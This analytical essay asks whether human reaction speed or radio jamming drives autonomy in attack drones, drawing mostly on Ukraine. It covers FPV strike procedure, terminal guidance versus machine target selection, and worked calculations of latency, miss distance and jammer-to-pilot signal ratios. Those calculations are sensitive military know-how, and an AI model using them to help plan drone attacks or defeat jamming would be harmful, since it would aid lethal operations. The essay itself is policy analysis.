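# Does Reaction Speed or Jamming Drive Autonomy in Drone Warfare?

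## The question and the terms it needs

Drone warfare is the use of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats to find and attack targets. In Russia's war against Ukraine, it has become the main way to strike targets near the front. By 2025, Ukrainian forces were using drones to engage 80 to 85 percent of their front-line targets, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) Institute's *Harnessing Ukraines Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025). A person still flies most of these aircraft by remote control, but since 2023 onboard software in some models has taken over part of the pilot's work. The reason militaries want this is disputed. Better radio links would slow the change if the reason is unreliable radio, but not if it is that humans react too slowly.

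Suppose a soldier several kilometers behind the front is steering an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap attack drone flown through its own camera, toward a truck. A few hundred meters short of the truck, the picture turns to static. The soldier had time to aim but has lost the connection. Now suppose a ship's gun must fire at a missile that is seconds away. The crew's connection to the gun works, but they may be too slow to find the missile, assess it and aim by hand. Automation would help in both cases, but a better radio link would help only the soldier flying the drone.

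The speed claim is that combat increasingly moves too fast for people to perceive and decide, so a force that waits for them loses to one that doesn't. One of its theorists, the former Pentagon official Bob Work, said in an article carried by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, that no human could keep up with jammers that scan and adjust by themselves. The jamming claim is that enemy interference cuts the connection between drone and operator so often that a drone must do more on its own to hit anything. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that when the control link is cut, the operator can no longer guide the drone along its final path. The same causal claim appears in the Norwegian headline of Valle (2026), *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine").

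Other causes may matter as much as reaction speed and jamming. One is avoiding detection, since radio detectors can't pick up a drone that transmits nothing. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drones might escape early warning for this reason. Another is pilot safety. Russia's Rubicon drone center hunts drone pilots, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* lists launching from farther away among autonomy's benefits.

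Labor is another driver. In *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike. Cost also matters, because if drones hit more often, fewer are needed for each target. Another driver is institutional interest, the stake that officials and companies have in a program once it exists. It gives people whose careers and contracts depend on autonomy reasons to buy it apart from jamming and speed. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. By December 2026, officials were working to deadlines for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare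 Command*.

### How an FPV strike works, and how the link fails

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes a typical mission, drawing on six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. When the team receives a request, it prepares a drone carrying up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. It may then have to wait, sometimes for half an hour, because as many as a dozen crews share a handful of radio frequencies. The pilot puts on video goggles and takes off. To save money, the drone is built without a compass, satellite receiver or inertial sensors for navigation. The pilot therefore relies on knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually watches the same video and pictures from reconnaissance drones. When the drone reaches the target, up to about 10 kilometers away, the pilot picks a point on it and flies the drone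 into it, and the charge explodes on impact.

In the best conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike; a good mortar crew needs less than five. The engagement cycle is this whole span, from finding a target to hitting it, including approvals and flight. Latency is the much shorter delay between an event in front of the drone and the moment the pilot's correction takes effect. Ukrainian operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described signal delays of two to three seconds. People who say that war is getting too fast may mean either the cycle or the latency. Software that steers the final dive removes the latency but leaves nearly all of the 15 minutes.

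The link between pilot and drone carries video to the pilot's goggles and commands for pitch, roll, yaw and throttle back to the drone. Losing either one for more than a moment usually ruins the attack, because an FPV drone cannot really hover or fly slowly while the pilot waits for the signal to return.

Jamming drowns a signal in stronger noise. According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters around something valuable, and large, generator-powered equipment that covers far wider areas. The portable jammers work because they are much closer to the drone than its pilot is, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 meters from it, the jammer is 40 times closer, and its noise arrives about 1,600 times stronger than the pilot's commands.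 Better antennas and frequency hopping (rapid switching between channels) narrow the gap, but the noise still gets stronger as the drone approaches its target.

Video has a different weakness. Its receiver is near the pilot, far from both the drone and the jammer, so power and a clear line of sight matter more. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes Russian jammers that scan for drone signals from elevated positions well behind the front, and explains that analog video, with its wide bandwidth and relatively high power, is easy to detect and overpower.

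Satellite navigation uses a separate signal from the link to the pilot. An enemy can jam the navigation signal, or "spoof" it by broadcasting false signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position, but neither affects the pilot's link. Spoofing hardly matters to an FPV drone with no satellite receiver, but it can send a long-range drone far off course.

The link can also fail without enemy action. Radio waves at these frequencies need a mostly clear path, and beyond the radio horizon, hills, tall buildings or the curve of the earth block them. A drone diving on a ground target often drops below that horizon in its last seconds. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes got around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it in after the signal died, though this made the strike less accurate. He calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle "by far", and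 hills and crowded frequencies contribute to it as well as jammers. The narrow claim that jamming drives autonomy is therefore part of a wider claim that lost links do. Fiber-optic drones, which unspool a thin glass cable behind them, avoid jamming without autonomy. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, as Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%*.

### Three functions a machine can take over

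The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes this problem within the Pentagon. Ukraine has no legal definition, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. The most workable starting point is an old definition from War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, which defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Under that definition, calling a weapon autonomous means very little unless the task is named. Three tasks matter for attack drones.

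Navigation is knowing where the drone is and keeping it on its route. Where satellite signals are unreliable, an onboard computer can compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Russia has fitted its long-range Geran attack drones with such a system, which uses Google map imagery, according to a Ukrainian defense adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A much cruder aid is the cruise control in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. It keeps the drone flying through a jammed area by holding its altitude, speed and direction.

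Terminal guidance, or last-mile guidance, is onboard steering over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this, a camera and small computer costing around $50 to $100. In a demonstration CSIS watched, the pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square closed around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone. According to the KSE Institute, drones can lock on this way from 500 to 5,000 meters away, depending on the camera and software. Since a portable jammer reaches 200 or 300 meters, the pilot can hand over control before the jamming begins.

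Target selection is the choice of which object to strike. Software makes this choice by matching what the camera records to categories of object from its training. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone toward the gas station and left the final choice of object to software trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached the tanks. That spring, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts had told Euromaidan Press that no weapon yet combined all of these functions.

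Engineers treat the functions as separate products. The Fourth Law's road map puts terminal guidance at its first level and target selection at its third, and in 2025 the company had fielded only the first. Writers are less careful to separate them. The CSIS study includes last-mile guidance in "autonomous navigation", so its navigation success rates partly describe the last few hundred meters of flight.

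Which function a military needs depends a good deal on where the link fails. If it fails 300 meters from a truck, the pilot has already seen the target, and terminal guidance is enough. If it fails 50 kilometers from a refinery, navigation to a known position may be enough. But if it fails that far from a vehicle that may have moved, nobody will see the target before the strike, and the drone has to pick it out itself. Lost links can therefore lead to machine target selection too, though less directly than to machine steering.

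### Who decides when the machine steers

Militaries describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to a strike. A human in the loop must approve each strike. A human on the loop can stop a strike but does not need to approve it. A human out of the loop takes no part after launch.

With VGI-9, a person chooses the target, although the drone steers itself during the final descent. The pilot flies to the area, searches it by video, confirms a target by eye and only then activates the lock. The drone then descends by itself. While the link holds, the pilot can still adjust its aim, for example toward a tank's thinnest armor. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the object the pilot picked, but the pilot can no longer call off the strike if a supposed truck turns out to be an ambulance. A gunner likewise can't call off a shell after firing it.

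Common usage blurs the distinction between steering a drone and choosing its target. CSIS describes a locked-on drone as proceeding "without a human in the loop", although a person has chosen the target and only the steering is automated. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) uses the same words for the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which people chose the place and, according to investigators, software chose what to hit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by target selection. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further human input. The Molniya meets that definition if the investigators are right, but a drone with VGI-9 does not. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

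The Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026). Because the same model can be used both ways, the number of "AI drones" is a poor measure of how many strikes a machine decides.

### What it means for a cause to drive adoption

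A cause drives adoption if, without it, militaries would have adopted less autonomy, adopted it later, or automated a different function. This is a stricter test than usefulness. For example, a drone bought to resist jamming may also react faster than its pilot, but speed did not drive the purchase if the army would have bought the same number at the same time for jamming resistance alone.

More than one cause can pass the test, and different causes may explain different functions. The same function can also have different causes. Terminal guidance is the obvious answer to a jammer beside the target, but CSIS notes that signal delay alone may make it necessary against a fast vehicle. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, reports that Ukraine has also put terminal guidance on faster interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, to catch Russia's jet-powered models. Closing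 speed is a plausible reason for using it there, even when the radio works.

Nobody can rerun the war without jammers, so the question has to be answered with several kinds of evidence, each with its own gap. The theories that reaction speed or lost links drive autonomy make predictions, but these help only where they differ. Calculations and controlled trials can show that a delay of a given length makes a pilot miss, or that a drone with terminal guidance still hits when the link is cut, but an army may buy autonomous drones for some other reason. Front-line statistics are closer to what soldiers face, but they record why drones failed, not why a ministry signed a contract. A unit's figures also depend on its sector and on which missions it refuses to fly.

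Sudden changes in the link between drone and operator, such as the spread of fiber-optic cable, are the closest thing to an experiment, because if jamming drives autonomy, drones that nobody can jam should need less of it. But tactics, prices and enemy defenses were changing in the same months. Investigators can learn from recovered weapons what a manufacturer built, sometimes down to the list of objects in the code. Motive is harder to infer, because a missing antenna is equally consistent with trying to escape jamming and trying to escape detection. The case for speed is strongest in air defense, so evidence from there is a poor guide to attacks on trucks and trenches. Evidence from other wars can show whether Ukraine's dense jamming and shortage of soldiers make it a special case. Official statements and budgets are the only direct evidence of motives, but they come from people who have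 programs to defend.

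## Why speed is expected to remove humans, and what rival explanations predict

The idea that the faster side wins is older than drones. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a maneuver and flies it. By then the enemy has moved, so the pilot starts again. If one pilot completes the loop faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

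The OODA loop applies to armies as well as pilots. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives an example in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American bombing destroyed headquarters and radio communications. Iraqi commanders could still locate American troops, but by the time they reacted, the troops had moved on. The Americans acted faster with people making the decisions on both sides. Boyd's idea gives an army a reason to be quicker than its enemy, but the argument for removing people needs further premises.

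### From a faster loop to a loop without people

One premise is that machines have already sped up the steps other than deciding. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but can't shorten a person's deliberation. As long as a person makes the decision, the cycle runs at human speed. A force that lets software decide as well would be faster by orders of magnitude.

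The argument also depends on a rival willing to do that. Bob Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre recalled the question in a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Work himself held that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that outpace human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded in 2016 that a less restrained competitor might force it to reconsider, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017).

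If one side removes people from its decisions and gains from it, the other has to follow. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed" and compares it to high-frequency trading, where algorithms respond to each other within milliseconds. Militaries that distrust the machines may adopt them anyway because staying slower seems worse. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war.

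Other scholars have asked how such a race would affect peace. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examined how two features of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control, might affect arms races and deterrence. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think might authorize commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, imagine two drone swarms close together in a crisis, each programmed to react to an attack within a split second. If the software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, the error could start a war.

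Altmann and Sauer also compare speed directly with lost links. They note that a weapon that needs no link is safe from disruption and hijacking, but "much more importantly" it avoids the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response. They conclude that operational speed "will reign supreme" in every domain.

Work wanted the Pentagon to invest in autonomy and Altmann and Sauer want a ban, but their agreement about speed is weaker evidence than it seems, because Altmann and Sauer, Horowitz and Scharre all cite Work for the point. The writings on stability are also mostly about what would happen if weapons became faster, and they don't test whether speed is why armies buy them.

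*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) is one of the speed argument's founding texts, but its case for autonomy in attack rests largely on interference. Work argued for machines that respond faster than people in air defense, cyber defense and electronic warfare. The strike weapons he described, however, were "semi-autonomous" and hardened against electronic and cyber attack, and he said engineers were modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to work without GPS.

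### How much of the cycle is human time?

Removing the human shortens the engagement cycle much only if the human step takes up a large share of it. If the cycle lasts *T* seconds and a person's approval takes *h* seconds, removing the approval shortens the cycle by at most the fraction *h*/*T*. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Jajcay's FPV team needed about 15 minutes for a strike in the best conditions, so a 10-second approval would take up about 1 percent of that time. If the crew first had to wait half an hour for a free radio frequency, the share would fall below 0.4 percent. In a 20-second engagement, such as a ship's defense against a missile, the same approval would take up half the time, and removing it would let the ship respond twice as fast.

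Dropping human approval also affects who strikes first much more in short engagements than in long ones. Suppose two drone crews are hunting each other. Each takes 15 minutes on average, and their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If one crew drops its 10-second approval, its chance of striking first rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent. If the average is instead 20 seconds and the standard deviation 4 seconds, the chance rises to about 96 percent.

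An FPV pilot may add less than 10 seconds to an attack. The pilot looks for the target while flying toward it, so much of the deciding happens during minutes the drone would spend in flight anyway. Letting software choose the target would therefore save little time, though it might free up a pilot.

In electronic warfare, by contrast, taking people out of the analysis could save days. When a US electronic-attack aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, the crew reportedly used to fly home, and specialists then reproduced and studied the signal. A response might follow some time later. Human analysis took up most of that cycle. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding two programs, ARC and BLADE, to work out a response during the mission itself.

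Approval's share of the engagement cycle is a poor guide to whether approval is too slow when a target is about to disappear. If a truck will be under trees in five seconds, a 10-second approval takes too long, so the relevant cycle starts when the truck comes into view. The share is also a poor guide for steering, because a two-second signal delay can cause a miss however long the mission lasts. Speed can therefore explain why terminal guidance is automated in a slow engagement without explaining why machines select targets.

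Several proponents of the speed argument accept a limit of this kind. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, argues that people "simply can't keep up" in time-critical combat and should instead set a weapon's parameters beforehand, activate it and let it work. But for "today's drone strikes" it accepts only a human in the loop, because operators have minutes to hours to decide. The essay dates from around 2018, when a drone strike usually meant a large aircraft watching its target for a long time. An FPV crew has less time than that, though still far more than a ship's crew under missile attack.

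Altmann and Sauer likewise leave room for human decisions when a few seconds of communication delay and a few minutes of thought would not lead to defeat. The Cipher Brief article restricts its argument to "a specific class of decisions" and draws its main evidence from cyber defense. By these sources' own standards, an attack on a parked truck is a weak case for removing people.

### Shorter cycles and machines fighting machines

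Defenders of the speed argument reply that engagement cycles won't stay this long. In missile defense, a narrow area, machines already fire without waiting for people, and Scharre expects this practice to spread. He imagines thousands of cooperating drones on both sides of a front, finding moving targets and reacting to one another while people watch like coaches on the sidelines. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human control.

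Cyber warfare shows that the time available to respond can shrink quickly. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a defender needs one day to review a repair, the review went from taking about 3 percent of the available time to taking all of it, so a safeguard that did almost no harm in 2025 could make the defender lose a year later.

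However, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometers, and decision software cannot eliminate that flight time. Even if finding the target and launching took no time, a 10-second approval would be under 3 percent of the cycle. The cycle becomes short only if the drone is already circling overhead when the target appears. If the dive then takes 10 seconds, a 10-second approval is again half the total. Loitering drones are therefore the most likely way for ground attack to come to resemble missile defense.

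With swarms, the problem is largely a shortage of labor, which is easy to confuse with slow reactions. Suppose 60 drones find targets at the same moment and one officer takes 10 seconds to approve each strike. The last drone waits 10 minutes, but ten officers would cut that to one minute. Extra officers would not help a drone that must dodge an interceptor within a second, because human reaction time is the limit there.

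Faster machines can also give people more time. Horowitz argues that in nuclear early warning, software that recognizes a missile launch sooner gives leaders longer to think before the missile lands. This works when the deadline is fixed, as it is by a missile's flight time, but not in a race where the enemy uses every saved second too. Horowitz also doubts that militaries would readily give up control, since they want weapons that work and prefer to keep command of them. His argument concerns nuclear forces, where a mistake is far more serious than wasting an FPV drone, so it applies only weakly to drone warfare.

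Speed can also weaken human judgment without removing the human. In *Governing Acceleration*, published in Oxford Political Review, Anisha Mohammed argues that AI's main effect so far has been to hurry human decisions, and that political leaders can choose to slow them down. The Cipher Brief article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. According to reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, operators were under pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to verify. Because a human still gave approval, a count of weapons with no human in the loop would not include such cases.

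The reply has a timing problem, because Scharre expects combat beyond human speed to take several decades to arrive and says the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled and do not cooperate. A forecast for the 2040s or later can't explain why a drone crew wanted terminal guidance in 2024, unless armies are buying for a race they expect, which is possible. Horowitz remarks that perception, rather than reality, influences national behavior. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that visions of autonomous weapons already prompt investment and policy, although weapons fully beyond human control remain mostly a concept. Speed could therefore drive a ministry's research budget while having little to do with what front-line units ask for.

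### What a lost link leaves the machine to do

According to the lost-link argument, armies will put a computer on a drone if that is easier or cheaper than restoring a link cut by jammers or terrain. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s defense editor, calls terminal guidance that gets around electronic warfare in Ukraine the "paradigmatic case" of autonomy today. His view is nearly the reverse of Altmann and Sauer's 2017 ranking.

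When a drone loses contact with its pilot, it takes over whatever part of the task is unfinished. If the pilot locks onto a truck from 500 meters away and then loses the link, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour needs 18 seconds to cover that distance. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 200 meters in that time, but the drone's camera can follow it all the way.

Suppose the link fails much earlier, and the drone arrives 10 minutes after anyone last saw the truck. The truck could have moved almost 7 kilometers by then, so the drone must search for it and, when it finds several vehicles, pick one.

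Lost links therefore lead to machine target selection only when nobody can see through the weapon's sensors at the moment of choice and nobody could know beforehand exactly where the target would be. Even then, an army can decline to attack, so it lets the machine choose only if it would rather accept the machine's mistakes than leave the target alone.

Some weapons met these conditions long before FPV drones. The Cove article describes the Captor mine, a torpedo anchored to the seabed, which the United States fielded in 1979. The mine launched itself when its sensors detected a designated type of target within range. Radio travels poorly through seawater, and nobody could know when a submarine would pass. The United States also has wire-guided torpedoes that become autonomous when the operator cuts the wire.

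Israel's Harpy drone flies to an area chosen before launch, circles until it detects a radar's emissions and dives into the radar. ECFR's *Flash Wars* notes that it does this without a specific human order. Harpy and mines are awkward examples for the speed argument because, for most of their mission, they could wait for human approval if someone had a way to give it. Speed may still matter at the end for Harpy, since a radar crew can switch off its transmitter, but the drone has to search because the radar's position is uncertain.

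The weakest premise of the jamming argument is that onboard computing is a better response to jamming than an improved link. Altmann and Sauer point out that a chain of relays, each within sight of the next, can keep a person in control without necessarily revealing the weapon's position. Fiber-optic cable is another option. Where such a link is available and cheap, armies may respond to jamming by adding cable and relays instead of autonomy. Lost links also don't explain why an army would exclude a person whose connection works.

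### Detection, labor and cost

Radio silence hides the pilot as well as the drone. Work said in 2015 that Ukrainian commanders had come under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of using their radios. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to be stealthier for the same reason. A crew that wants to stay hidden chooses to switch off the drone's link, perhaps from the moment of launch, whereas jamming cuts a link the crew wanted to keep.

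Armies that want to save labor have a reason to automate long, dull tasks. A unit short of pilots would gain far more from automating the hours spent waiting, flying out and searching than from automating the last three seconds of a dive. Work wanted to replace several operators for each unmanned system with a single commander directing a whole swarm. Terminal guidance alone would not achieve that, because somebody would still have to fly each drone to its target, although the guidance might let less skilled pilots do the job.

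Cost is not a fully independent explanation, because a low price makes it easier to act on any of the other causes. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100. The module raises the price of each attempt by 20 percent, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 20 percent to above 24 percent. The calculation is the same whether drones were missing because of jamming, hills or pilot error, so the price can't be used to identify the cause.

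Work also suggested a political motive for autonomy. He hypothesized that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate" toward full automation because they see their own people as the weak link. If he was right, Russia should hand over more decisions to machines than Ukraine does when both face the same jamming and equally fast targets.

### Where the explanations predict different things

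Each prediction in the table follows from one cause acting alone, which never happens in practice.

| | Reaction speed | Lost links | Avoiding detection | Labor and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which weapons automate first?** | Missile defenses and interceptor drones, then attack drones that chase fast targets | Drones that fly near jammers or beyond the radio horizon, and undersea weapons | Drones whose signals give away their route or their crew | Weapons that armies use in large numbers and that need many people per strike |
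| **Which function goes first?** | Approval of targets where seconds count; terminal guidance where signal delay causes misses | Whatever remains to be done when contact ends, usually terminal guidance or navigation | Navigation, because the drone must fly most of its route in silence | Navigation and search, which take up the most working hours |
| **What happens when an unjammable link appears?** | Little changes, because the person is still slow | Demand for autonomy falls among drones that can use the new link | Demand falls only if the new link is also hard to detect | Little changes, because each drone still needs a pilot |
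| **What happens when a link is cut?** | The cut creates no new reason to automate | Remotely flown drones fail, those with onboard guidance keep hitting, and armies order more of them | Drones that were already silent carry on as before | Wasted drones raise the cost of each hit, but the need for pilots stays the same |
| **What happens where nobody jams?** | Autonomy still spreads wherever combat is fast enough | Remote control survives, except where terrain or distance blocks the signal | Autonomy spreads if the enemy can locate transmitters | Autonomy spreads fastest where soldiers are scarce or expensive |

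Terminal guidance on an FPV drone fits almost every explanation. It helps when a jammer or a hill blocks the signal, when the signal is delayed, and when the pilot is inexperienced, so we can infer little about why armies wanted it from how many drones have it. Where machine target selection first appears is better evidence. Missile defense would favor speed as the explanation, while slow drones sent after vehicles far beyond the front line would favor lost links or radio silence.

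Drones controlled by fiber-optic cable should help show whether reaction speed or jamming drives autonomy, because the cable prevents jamming but leaves the human operator as slow as before. The cable also removes the radio link that an enemy could detect, so these drones can't separate the effect of jamming from that of detection. Separating those two would take a radio link that resists jamming but is still easy to detect. If cable drones replace radio drones only on short missions, autonomy could keep growing on long ones, and total sales of guidance modules might rise even if jamming is the cause.

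If lost links are the reason for autonomy, an army has no need to exclude a pilot who can see the target, so the software can wait for the pilot's decision while the link still works. If reaction speed is the reason, the software should act without waiting, even over a perfect connection. Ukraine's VGI-9 waits, which fits the lost-link explanation better.

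## Calculations and controlled trials of human delay and lost links

Two formulas give a first estimate of whether a pilot is too slow. The time available equals the distance to the target divided by the closing speed, which is how fast that distance shrinks. If nobody allows for latency, the miss distance equals the target's speed across the drone's path multiplied by the latency. Latency includes both the pilot's reaction time and the link's delay, so a late correction doesn't by itself mean that the pilot was slow.

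### How long people, machines and links take

How quickly people react depends on how much they have to work out. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a paper on autonomous motor racing, cites research in which people typically took 600 to 700 milliseconds to react while driving. In a simpler test, where people just pressed a button when they saw a signal, elite racing drivers took about 330 milliseconds and other participants about 370. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that expert drone racers take 220 milliseconds on average from seeing to steering, compared with 40 for the paper's racing software, Swift.

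Pilots can offset part of their delay by anticipating. *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* cites experiments in which racers' eyes moved to a point on the course before their hands moved the controls. That works on a course the pilot has memorized, but when a truck swerves without warning, the pilot has to notice and interpret the movement before responding, so the driving figures are probably a better guide to the delay.

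The link adds its own delay. Distance adds almost nothing because radio waves cover 10 kilometers in about 33 microseconds, but video compression, relays and resending lost data all take time. In a remote-driving experiment, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), the median delay before the researchers added any was about 62 milliseconds for video and 8 to 10 milliseconds for commands. Ukrainian operators described a delay of two to three seconds to CSIS, roughly 30 to 40 times the experiment's video and command delays combined. CSIS mentions the figure in a list of stresses on pilots and gives no measurements, so it is safer to treat it as a delay that a bad link can cause than as normal for an FPV drone.

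| | Delay | Distance a truck moves at 15 m/s | Distance a drone flies at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swift racing software** | 0.04 s | 0.6 m | 1 m |
| **Expert drone racer** | 0.22 s | 3.3 m | 5.5 m |
| **Person driving a car** | 0.6–0.7 s | 9–10.5 m | 15–17.5 m |
| **Link delay reported in Ukraine** | 2–3 s | 30–45 m | 50–75 m |

### Three attacks worked through

A truck crossing the drone's path at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers an hour) moves almost 4 meters in about 0.25 seconds, the total delay for a skilled pilot with a good link. If the pilot aimed at the middle of a 7-meter truck, the drone would pass just behind it. With a 2-second delay, the drone would miss the aim point by 30 meters.

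Pilots can lead a target by aiming at where it will be. If the truck keeps its speed and direction, a perfect lead removes the whole miss. The remaining error comes from anything the driver does after the last picture the pilot can use. For steady braking or turning, that error is half the acceleration times the square of the delay. If the truck brakes at 3 meters per second squared, the error is about 9 centimeters with a delay of 0.25 seconds and 6 meters with a delay of 2 seconds. Leading therefore almost solves the problem for a pilot with a good link, but a pilot with a bad one can still miss by meters if the driver brakes or turns unexpectedly.

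Delay also makes pilots overshoot. They see an old picture, keep steering after the error has gone and then have to steer back. In the simplest textbook model, the pilot moves the drone sideways at a speed equal to the visible error times a constant, *k*. The side-to-side swings die out only if *k* times the delay stays below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a pilot who sees the drone 1 meter off line can correct at up to about 6 meters per second. With a delay of 2 seconds, the limit is about 0.8 meters per second, which is too slow to help much in the last moments of a dive.

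Experiments on delay support the general point, though none involved attack drones. In the remote-driving experiment, software kept a vehicle in its lane while the researchers lengthened the delay in steps, with 30 runs at each. Performance worsened out of proportion to the delay. The software always responded in the same way, so slow human reflexes can't explain the result. Evidence on people is more mixed. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (Zhao, Allison and colleagues, 2018) reviews one experiment in which people driving real cars through a slalom adapted to delayed video, and another in which delay made helicopter pilots fly worse. An FPV pilot is probably more like the helicopter pilots, since a car can slow down and an FPV drone mostly can't.

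The operator's time also depends on the direction of approach. CSIS notes that an operator has more time when chasing a vehicle from behind and less when approaching head-on, and that a crossing target needs constant realignment. At 25 meters per second, a drone 300 meters behind the same truck takes 30 seconds to reach it, while a drone 300 meters in front takes 7.5 seconds. Pilots who can choose their approach can gain time without automation.

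If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 210 meters per second and one detects the other at 1 kilometer, they meet in under 5 seconds. That is too short for a 10-second approval, and a link with a 2-second delay leaves room for about two corrections. Steering is more feasible than these times suggest if someone has already decided to attack and the link is good. If the target accelerates sideways at about 1 g, the error is 0.3 meters for a pilot with a total delay of 0.25 seconds. It is 2 meters, enough to miss a small drone, for a pilot who needs 0.65 seconds to take in what happened. So reflexes matter most in this case when the target surprises the pilot, and the shortage of time is more severe for deciding than for steering.

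A slow drone attacking a parked vehicle is the opposite case. From 500 meters away at 25 meters per second, the pilot has 20 seconds before impact, and because the vehicle doesn't move, the miss formula gives a miss distance of zero at any latency. But if wind pushes the drone sideways at 2 meters per second, a 2-second delay allows 4 meters of drift before a correction takes effect. Replacing a pilot who reacts in 220 milliseconds with software that reacts in 40, on the same link, would reduce the drift by less than 40 centimeters.

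### What jamming and terrain do to the same attacks

One formula gives a nearby jammer's advantage over a distant pilot. If *P* stands for transmitter power and *d* for distance to the drone, then in open air:

noise ÷ commands = (*P* of jammer ÷ *P* of pilot) × (*d* to pilot ÷ *d* to jammer)²

On its own, the formula overstates how effective jammers are. With equal transmitters and a pilot 10 kilometers from the target, the noise would be as strong as the commands when the drone was still 5 kilometers from the target. Yet the portable jammers that CSIS describes reach only 200 to 300 meters. At that distance, the formula predicts noise more than a thousand times as strong as the commands, so other factors must make up the difference. Frequency hopping forces the jammer to spread its power over many channels, directional antennas strengthen the pilot's signal relative to the noise, obstacles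 near the ground weaken the noise, and a portable jammer may have a weak transmitter.

If those advantages stay the same, the jammed radius is about one-fortieth of the distance from the jammer to the nearest friendly transmitter. With the pilot 10 kilometers away, the radius is 250 meters, and the defender would need about four times the power to double it. A relay drone 2 kilometers from the target would shrink it to 50 meters. Real signals near the ground don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a better link is a serious alternative to onboard software. But CSIS points out that relays are not always available or reliable at the front.

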